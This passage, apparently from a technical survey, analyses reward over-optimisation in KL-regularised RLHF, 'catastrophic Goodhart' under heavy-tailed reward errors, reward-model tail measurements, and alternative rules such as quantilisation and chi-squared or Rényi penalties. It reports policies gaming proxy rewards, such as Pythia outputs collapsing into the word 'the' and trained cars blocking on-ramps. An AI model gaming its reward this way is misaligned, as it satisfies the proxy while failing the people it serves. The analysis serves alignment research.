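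Papers on RLHF often use $\beta$ for the penalty weight, which is $1/\beta$ here. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), the formula appeared earlier in control theory, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Real training algorithms only approximate the objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, so a trained model won't follow the Gibbs distribution exactly.

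The penalty does help in practice. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), models trained on an ordinary proxy reward performed much better with the penalty than without it.

### When the error is harmless

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as $R = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. If $V$ and $X$ are independent under the starting policy, the Gibbs distribution reweights them separately, because $e^{\beta R} = e^{\beta V} e^{\beta X}$. $V$ then has the same distribution as if the developers had trained on it directly with the same $\beta$.

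The error still increases the divergence needed for a given gain in true utility. If $V$ and $X$ are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, a $\beta$ of 1 raises average true utility by 1 with a divergence of 1 nat, compared with 0.5 nats without the error. With a divergence of 10 nats, average true utility rises by 3.2 instead of 4.5.

Kwa and colleagues' fourth theorem states that if utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, average true utility rises without limit as the penalty weight goes to zero. Strictly, this requires tails that fall faster than every exponential. If the error has an exponential tail with rate 1, the Gibbs distribution exists only for $\beta$ below 1, so with normal utility as above, the gain in average true utility stays below 1 however high the proxy reward goes. At $\beta = 0.99$, average true utility is up by 0.99,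 while the average error is up from 1 to 100.

### High reward with no true gain

If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no divergence from the starting policy. The earlier theorem about heavy tails showed this for distributions of a single number, and the third theorem extends it to language models, which choose one token at a time.

The proof applies the earlier construction to whole texts, moving a little probability onto those with extremely high rewards. A language model can produce exactly the resulting distribution by giving each token the probability that it comes next in a text drawn from that distribution. The divergence between the original and modified distributions of texts is the sum of the divergences at the individual tokens, so the divergence at each token is small too.

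These policies gain almost no true utility if utility is light-tailed, because a very small change in policy can then change average utility only very slightly. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with an ordinary penalty is more likely to make reward and divergence both grow without limit, which could still raise true utility. They are more pessimistic about training with a fixed limit on divergence. Suppose a model can change the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits errors, and how extreme those errors are. To exploit more extreme errors within the limit, it has to exploit them less often or let quality fall. Once those errors supply most of the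 reward, exploiting them less often loses a lot of reward, while letting quality fall loses very little.

Kwa and colleagues produced the failure deliberately in Pythia 1B, a small language model. They added an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often a response used the word "the", and adjusted the penalty during training to keep the divergence near a target. The model first wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than normal. Later its responses were mostly that word, and the proxy reward passed one billion.

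Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, used a subtler distortion, raising the size of each reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. With the power of 8, a reward of 2 becomes 256 and a reward of 3 becomes 6,561. This makes the tails heavy without changing which of two responses scores higher. Under the KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the model moved away from its starting policy, but the score from a stronger reward model, which stood in for true utility, rose at first and then collapsed.

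### Selecting everything above a threshold

The error's tail also matters for optimisation that doesn't involve KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues consider a simpler method that keeps only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold $t$. If the error $X$ is independent of utility, a response with true utility $v$ passes with probability $P(X > t - v)$. The table shows this probability for a response with a utility of 2 divided by the probability for one with a utility of 0.

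| Distribution of the error | Threshold 10 | Threshold 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviation 1) | 80 million | about $10^{86}$ |
| Exponential (rate 1) | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Pareto (exponent 2) | 1.6 | 1.04 |

When a reward model's errors are normally distributed, very large errors are so rare that even a little true utility makes a response far more likely to get a high score. If the errors follow a Pareto distribution instead, almost every high score comes from an extreme error, which is nearly as likely in a poor response as in a good one.

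The fifth and sixth theorems make this precise. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and utility has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average utility of the selected responses returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. If utility has no maximum and the error's tail falls faster than every exponential, and does so regularly enough, average utility rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of its error.

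Exponential errors fall between normal and heavy-tailed ones. They multiply the chance of passing by $e^{rv}$, where $r$ is the rate, so the selected responses follow a Gibbs distribution over true utility with $\beta = r$. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for bounded utility and the best of $n$ responses. As $n$ grows, average true utility approaches that of a Gibbs distribution whose $\beta$ is the rate at which the error's tail eventually decays. This rate is infinite for normal errors and zero for heavy-tailed ones. If half of all responses are correct, the share of selected responses that are correct approaches 100% under normal errors, 73% under exponential errors with rate 1, and 50% under heavy-tailed errors.

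The decline may not appear until $n$ is large. In simulations by Kwa and colleagues, true utility under lognormal and Student's t errors usually rose until $n$ reached 100 to 1,000 and then fell. Gui and colleagues found no fall by $n = 512$ with a t-distribution whose tails are barely heavier than a normal distribution's, although their theorem guarantees one eventually. The best of $n$ responses usually comes from the top $1/n$ of scores, so testing with a few hundred responses can't rule out a heavy tail at higher scores.

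### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured how two reward models from before 2025, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also measured Starling's scores for 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens generated by the chat model Llama 2 7B. Each score is the sum of utility and error. If the scores are light-tailed, the errors probably are too, because otherwise heavy tails in utility would have to cancel out heavy tails in error.

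They compared the sorted scores with those expected from normal and exponential distributions. They also used the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the ratios of the $k$ highest scores to the $(k+1)$-th highest. For a Pareto tail, this average stays close to one divided by the tail exponent over a range of values of $k$.

Pythia's scores for random tokens looked normal. Starling's scores for generated text also looked normal apart from some left skew, and the Hill estimator never settled for them. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 among the highest scores, which would mean a Pareto exponent of 5, but the estimate fluctuated among lower scores. The generated text is the more relevant test because a language model starts training from sensible text rather than random tokens.

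Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also used a search algorithm that repeatedly changes tokens to raise the score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts. But Llama would produce this sequence with a log-probability of only −1,340, or about −10 per token. A policy that produces it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama has a divergence of about

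$$0.01 \times (\ln 0.01 + 1{,}340) \approx 13.4 \text{ nats}$$

and raises the average reward by only $0.01 \times (2.24 + 0.33) \approx 0.026$. With a normally distributed reward, the same divergence could buy a gain of 5.2 standard deviations. For the failure in the third theorem, a search would have to find sequences with far higher rewards or far less extreme improbability.

The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so it can't rule out such cases. A model with a limited input length has finitely many inputs, so its scores can be at most "effectively" heavy-tailed.

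Later work suggests that such measurements are easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a standard tail distribution or formally check that its parameters were stable. Zhou studied scores from a toxicity classifier, using an index that is positive for Pareto-like tails and zero for exponential ones. Adding noise to a language model seemed to raise the index by 0.28 with 2,000 texts per condition, but the difference was only 0.009 with 30,000. The scores for all four language models tested seemed to have very heavy tails when expressed as probabilities, but light tails when converted to log-odds. Both problems produce false signs of heavy tails, so they cast more doubt on Starling's ambiguous result than on the light-tailed ones.

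Zhang and colleagues agree that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a language model to attack a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model by searching for token sequences, which did not have to make sense, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail. A reward model that looks light-tailed before training may therefore have a heavier upper tail once a language model has learned to exploit it.

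### Over-optimisation without heavy tails

Optimising a proxy can reduce true utility even without heavy tails. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models against reward models of different sizes and judged the results with a separate reference model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes their main finding as a gap between the proxy and reference scores, plotted against divergence from the starting policy. With enough optimisation, the reference score fell while the proxy score kept rising. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes, and that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows it, but with diminishing returns.

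Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their fourth theorem seems to rule this out if reward models are light-tailed. Their preferred explanation is that the errors are not independent of utility. The Gibbs distribution makes it possible to see how this matters. Differentiating average true utility with respect to $\beta$ gives

$$\frac{dE[V]}{d\beta} = \mathrm{Cov}(V, R)$$

where the covariance is over the responses that the current policy produces. True utility rises as long as higher-scoring responses are also better on average among those the model now gives. When that relationship reverses, a higher $\beta$ makes the model worse. In a small worked example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the proxy overrates some rare, low-quality outputs. Stronger optimisation first raises average true reward from 0.31 to 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40. The example has a finite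 set of outputs, so heavy tails play no part.

An error can be light-tailed, average zero at every level of utility, and still cause trouble. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 if utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Nearly every very high score then comes from a large error in a mediocre response, so the average utility of the selected responses approaches 1 instead of rising without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but selection still favours the top of the range from −1 to 1.)

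Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse a similar case in which each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose the scores in both groups are normal. Right answers score $d$ points higher on average, but the standard deviation of wrong answers is larger by $s$ points. Taking the best of a few answers helps because right answers score higher on average. With enough answers, the highest score usually belongs to a wrong one. The highest scores of the two groups are roughly level at

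$$n^* = e^{\frac{1}{2}(d/s)^2}$$

This kind of error can do serious harm or make almost no practical difference, depending on how much the scores of wrong answers vary. If right answers score 1 point higher on average with a standard deviation of 1, $n^*$ is about 7 when the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, and about 270,000 when it is 1.2.

Dependence between error and true utility can also make heavy-tailed errors worse. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case in which large errors occur mainly in responses with almost no true utility. With a Pareto exponent of 2, responses with an error above 10 have an average utility of 0.01, compared with 1 across all responses. Optimising the proxy then drives true utility towards its minimum instead of back to its starting value. If utility and error are jointly normal and utility varies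 more than error, true utility keeps rising even if the two are correlated.

Combining several reward models can reduce the damage, but *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the damage persists when the models make the same errors.

Experiments with real reward models confirm that over-optimisation occurs, but their results differ on how common it is. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, took the best of up to 1,024 responses from small language models on school maths, competition maths and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy typically rose and then fell as the number of responses grew. They also report that tails range from light to heavy across prompts. However, their scores lie between 0 and 1, and they call a tail "heavy" when many responses score close to the maximum. That is almost the opposite of having a few extreme scores, so the finding doesn't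 contradict the measurements by Kwa and colleagues.

Gui and colleagues found that failures were rarer. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt, and checked whether the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than average. This happened in 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. One of the six involved Starling-7B, whose scores for generated text had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. Choosing the program that Starling-7B scored highest out of 32 was 16.5 percentage points less accurate than choosing one at random.

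Gui and colleagues then tried to predict which combinations would benefit from using fewer responses. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the correctness of the top-scoring responses predicted this with an accuracy of 0.98, and the reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking responses predicted it with 0.97. The spread of the highest scores, which can be calculated without knowing which responses are correct, was below chance at 0.36.

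## Choice rules and measures that survive heavy tails

The logit rule fails under heavy tails because, as utility $u$ increases, $e^{\beta u}$ grows faster than options with that utility become rare. A replacement can ignore the size of utility differences, compress the utility scale, or leave utility unchanged and penalise rare, large departures from the default more heavily than KL divergence does.

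### Choosing from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor proposed the first kind of replacement, quantilisation, in a 2016 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. The agent ranks the options by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction $f$ of the default distribution:

$$p(x) = \begin{cases} q(x)/f & \text{if } x \text{ is in the top fraction } f \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

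A quantiliser chooses at random from the top fraction $f of options under the default distribution. Each option it might choose is $1/f$ times as likely as under the default, so its divergence from the default is exactly $\log(1/f)$, whatever the shape of the tail. For $f = 0.01$ this is 6.6 bits. If utility is normal, the agent averages 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. If utility has a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, it averages 20, compared with a default average of 2. One can also estimate $f$ from an agent's results. When options vary continuously, a quantiliser's average score on Yudkowsky's rank-based measure is $\log_2(1/f)$ plus the 1.44 bits that random choice averages.

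Taylor's aim was safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the main result that a quantiliser's expected cost is at most $1/f$ times that of following the default. This holds for any non-negative cost, even one missing from the utility function. If the default causes an accident once in a million choices, a quantiliser with $f = 0.01$ causes one at most once in 10,000. By contrast, the distribution that raised average Pareto utility from 2 to 102 using 0.0008 nats made the best options 50 million times as likely.

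Quantilisation also has the highest expected utility of any rule that never makes an option more than $1/f$ times as likely as the default does, because it gives the best options as much probability as that limit allows. The guarantee is only as good as the default, and *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to use human behaviour as the default: people may forget some failures when they specify a reward, but they should not forget the mistakes they often make.

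MIRI notes that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the factor $1/f$ can compound. If a disaster requires the same unusual action ten times in a row, a quantiliser with $f = 0.1$ can make it ten billion times as likely as the default does.

Quantilisation has two weaknesses as a description of behaviour. It gives zero probability to everything outside the top fraction, so one careless choice refutes the model. Its probabilities also don't depend on how much better one option is than another. In the earlier menu, with one option worth a million and 999 worth between 0 and 1, a quantiliser with $f = 0.01$ takes the option worth a million only one time in ten, and otherwise takes one worth about 1.

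### The power rule

The power rule, which fitted the centipede game, does respond to magnitude. With a default distribution it becomes

$$p(x) \;\propto\; q(x)\,u(x)^{\beta} = q(x)\,e^{\beta \ln u(x)}$$

This rule is the Gibbs distribution with the logarithm of utility in place of utility. A Pareto density with exponent $\alpha$ is proportional to $u^{-\alpha-1}$. Multiplying it by $u^\beta$ gives another Pareto density, with exponent $\alpha - \beta$, so the rule is well defined for every $\beta$ below $\alpha$. If utility is lognormal, its logarithm is normal and the rule is well defined for every $\beta$.

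Even when the rule exists, average utility is finite only if $\alpha - \beta$ is above 1. With $\alpha = 2$, average utility is 3 at $\beta = 0.5$ and infinite at $\beta = 1$. The average of log utility is $1/(\alpha-\beta)$, which is finite whenever the rule exists.

Using log utility also fixes the minimum-divergence measure, which was zero for every agent when utilities were Pareto. If the comparison distribution has to match the agent's average log utility instead, the best-fitting $\beta$ is 1.78 for an agent that reliably finds options worth about 102 and 1.93 for one that reliably finds options worth a million. The minimum divergences are 8.7 and 34 bits, respectively.

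Long menus also cause fewer problems. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the agent picks the best option about 1.9% of the time on a typical menu of 1,000 options and 0.06% of the time on a typical menu of one million. Under the logit rule with $\beta = 0.1$, the agent picked the best option over 99.99% of the time on a typical menu of one million.

However, the rule still needs positive utilities and a meaningful zero. If the analyst counts £100 already in the agent's bank account, the odds between £1 and £2 become almost even, but the odds between £10,000 and £20,000 hardly change and the tail exponent stays the same. The choice of zero therefore mainly affects predictions about ordinary options. The rule also can't handle losses, so it is unsuitable for many financial applications.

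### Bounded utilities

A transform $g$ that keeps utility between 0 and 1 guarantees that the Gibbs distribution exists, as any maximum on utility does. One such transform is

$$g(u) = \frac{u}{u+c}$$

where $c$ is the utility at which $g$ reaches one half. The choice of $c$ largely determines what the logit rule then predicts. These are the odds in favour of the better of two equally common options at $\beta = 10$:

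| Options | c = 10 | c = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or 1 | 60 to 1 | 1.09 to 1 |
| 1,000 or 10 | 134 to 1 | 134 to 1 |
| 100,000 or 1,000 | 1.1 to 1 | 134 to 1 |

An agent with $c = 10$ chooses carefully among ordinary options but barely distinguishes extraordinary ones, while an agent with $c = 1{,}000$ and the same $\beta$ does the reverse. So $\beta$ cannot be interpreted unless the analyst also reports $c$ and can justify it.

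If a hard cap makes every option worth more than 10 count as 10, then as $\beta$ goes to infinity the agent chooses among those options in proportion to their default probabilities. For Pareto utilities with exponent 2, this is quantilisation with $f = 0.01$, so the cap itself sets the agent's maximum strength at 6.6 bits.

The transform also has to apply to each outcome separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a bounded function to the average reward and then subtracting a KL penalty doesn't prevent catastrophic Goodhart. Once the bounded function is near its maximum, the agent can improve its score only by reducing the divergence, which it can do by exploiting rarer extremes.

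### A bound from the chi-squared divergence

The remaining approach leaves utility alone and changes the divergence. Write $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$ for how many times as likely an option is as under the default. KL divergence averages $\ln w$ over the agent's choices, so making an option a thousand times as likely contributes only 6.9 nats each time the agent chooses it. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,q) = E_q\!\left[(w-1)^2\right] = E_p[w] - 1$$

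and it averages $w$ itself, so the same option contributes about a thousand.

This is enough to limit the gain in utility. Let $\mu$ be the default average. Since $w$ averages 1 under the default,

$$E_p[u] - \mu = E_q\!\left[(w-1)(u-\mu)\right]$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Therefore

$$E_p[u] - \mu \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2(p\,\|\,q)\;\mathrm{Var}_q(u)}$$

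The only condition is that utility has finite variance under the default, which is much weaker than the light tail the KL bound requires.

A Pareto distribution with exponent 3 has an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75, so the gain is at most $0.87\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The gain reaches this bound when $w - 1$ is proportional to $u - \mu$, that is, when the weights rise linearly with utility. The steepest such line without negative probabilities is $w = 2(u-1)$, which doubles average utility to 3 with a chi-squared divergence of 3.

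Larger gains require the agent to drop options with $u$ below a threshold $t$ and weight the rest in proportion to $u - t$. The average is then $3t$, and the divergence satisfies $1 + \chi^2 = 4t^3$. The base-2 logarithm of $1 + \chi^2$ is a usable measure of strength. It is 2 bits for an average of 3, about 12 bits for an average of 30 and about 22 bits for an average of 300.

The table shows what happens when an agent moves a little probability above a high utility threshold, raising its average utility by 100. With heavy tails, this shift can barely increase KL divergence.

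| Threshold | KL (nats), exponent 3 | χ², exponent 3 | χ², exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 4.5 million | 35 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0021 | 4.4 billion | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.000003 | 4.4 trillion | 0.035 |

With exponent 3, achieving the gain at a higher threshold requires less KL divergence but more chi-squared divergence. With exponent 1.5, the variance is infinite and the required chi-squared divergence also shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. Chi-squared divergence therefore fails for the same reason as KL divergence, but only for heavier tails. The variance is also infinite at an exponent of exactly 2, so no bound exists there either.

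### Chi-squared penalties in practice

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this divergence to limit the damage from a faulty proxy reward. Suppose that proxy and true reward have a correlation of $r > 0$ under the starting policy, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus a remainder with variance $1 - r^2$. By the inequality above, a new policy can raise the average of that remainder by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$. The rest of any gain in the proxy must come from true reward:

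$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If the proxy and true reward have a correlation of 0.8, a policy that raises the proxy by 1 standard deviation at a chi-squared divergence of 1 must raise true reward by at least 0.5 standard deviations.

They compared the two penalties in five environments. In one, a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. Without a penalty, the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which let traffic on the motorway move freely. The table gives the median true reward for the best version of each penalty.

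| Environment | No penalty | Starting policy | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.6 | −12.3 | −10.2 | −10.7 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 9.2 | 16.4 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| Watering tomatoes (grid world) | 2.4 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 9.2 |

Chi-squared does better in four of the five, but the margin is large only in the grid world. For insulin dosing, what the penalty compared mattered far more than whether it used chi-squared. Penalising changes in the states the policy reaches and its actions there gave −47.6, while penalising changes in its action probabilities alone gave −74.8. Small changes in dose add up to very different glucose levels. Laidlaw and colleagues report the best penalty weight for each method, which developers couldn't identify without knowing the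 true reward.

Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a chi-squared penalty to the method's KL penalty. If rewards span a range $R$ and both penalties have weight $1/\beta$, the ideal policy makes no response more than roughly $1 + \beta R$ times as likely as it was before training. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is $e^{\beta R}$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 20$, the limit is roughly 21 with both penalties and 485 million with the KL penalty alone.

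A version of one of their examples shows why this matters even when rewards are bounded. A reliable response is worth 0.5 and has a default probability of one half. A rare response, with a default probability of 1 in 2,000, is worthless, but the reward model scores it at 1. All other responses are worth 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. At $\beta = 20$, the KL penalty produces a policy that gives the worthless response 96% of the time. Adding the chi-squared term reduces this to 0.5%. At $\beta = 7$, the KL penalty alone would have produced the reliable response 94% of the time, but a poor choice of $\beta$ does much more damage without the chi-squared term.

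Their experiment with a one-billion-parameter summarisation model follows the same pattern. At $\beta = 20$ and one pass through the data, a common setting, its summaries beat a baseline 56.5% of the time with the chi-squared term and 55.8% without it, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, the rates were 48% and 38%. At $\beta = 200$ and two passes, they were 52.8% with the term and 3.4% without it. This gap is partly because adding a second penalty at the same $\beta$ makes the total penalty stronger.

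### Rényi and Tsallis divergences

KL and chi-squared divergence belong to a family named after Alfréd Rényi. The Rényi divergence of order $k > 1$ is

$$D_k(p\,\|\,q) = \frac{1}{k-1}\,\ln E_q\!\left[w^k\right]$$

It approaches KL divergence as $k$ approaches 1, and equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$ at $k = 2$. Zhang and colleagues derive the policy with the highest average reward under a limit on this divergence. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only the very best options, the policy is

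$$p(x) \;\propto\; q(x)\,\big(u(x)-t\big)_+^{1/(k-1)}$$

where the plus sign means that options worth less than $t$ get zero probability, and the limit on the divergence determines $t$.

This is the power rule with $\beta = 1/(k-1)$ and utility measured from $t$. The limit sets the zero point, so the analyst no longer has to supply a meaningful one. The choice of $k$ determines how much magnitude matters. Near $k = 1$, the weights depend on it exponentially. As $k$ goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero and every option above $t$ gets the same weight relative to the default, which is quantilisation.

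The solution requires utility to have a finite moment of order $k/(k-1)$. For a Pareto distribution with exponent $\alpha > 1$, this means

$$k > \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}$$

An exponent of 3 requires an order above 1.5, an exponent of 1.5 requires an order above 3, and an exponent of 1.1 requires an order above 11. For lognormal utilities, any order above 1 works. Some order works whenever the default average is finite, but heavier tails require a rule that comes closer to ignoring magnitude.

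Extreme rewards have less influence because a power grows more slowly than an exponential. Zhang and colleagues credit the cutoff at $t$ for this, but the cutoff only removes poor options.

The experiments used Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 on the artificially distorted rewards that had made the reference score rise and then collapse under a KL penalty. With the Rényi penalties, the score typically rose and then levelled off. However, the comparison favours higher orders, because every run used the same penalty weight and the Rényi divergence between two distributions never falls as its order $k$ rises. A KL penalty with a larger weight might have prevented some of the collapse.

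The Tsallis divergence, $(E_q[w^k]-1)/(k-1)$, is an increasing function of the Rényi divergence of the same order, so limiting either one gives the same family of policies. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the corresponding change in reinforcement learning, a bonus based on Tsallis entropy, which can give clearly inferior actions a probability of exactly zero. That may be desirable in a trained system, but it is a drawback in a model of human choice, since people sometimes take such actions. Huang and colleagues' mixed penalty avoids this problem because its KL term keeps every probability above zero.

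Hsu and colleagues use the Tsallis family to select among a language model's responses. For each prompt, they choose an order between 1 and 2 based on how the highest scores are distributed. As the number of responses grew to 1,024, exponential weights eventually reduced accuracy, while linear weights stopped improving early. The adaptive rule reached higher accuracy than linear weights and avoided the decline seen with exponential weights. The experiment supports adjusting the order to the task, but it does not test the rule on heavy tails because the scores were bounded.

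The table compares the replacements with the logit rule. In the table, $\alpha$ is the exponent of a Pareto default with a finite average. The last two rows assume a fixed limit on the divergence. If the penalty weight were fixed instead, those two rules would depend on the units of utility, as the logit rule does at a fixed $\beta$.

| Rule | Unaffected by units? | Sensitive to magnitude? | Works for Pareto utilities? |
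|---|---|---|---|
| Logit rule | No | Yes, exponentially | No |
| Top fraction f | Yes, uses only ranks | No | Always |
| Power rule | Yes, but needs a fixed zero | Yes, through ratios | If β < α |
| Bounded transform | Only if its constant is converted too | Until it saturates | Always |
| Chi-squared limit | Yes | Yes, linearly above a threshold | If α > 2 |
| Rényi or Tsallis limit of order k | Yes | Yes, as a power 1/(k−1) above a threshold | If k > α/(α−1) |
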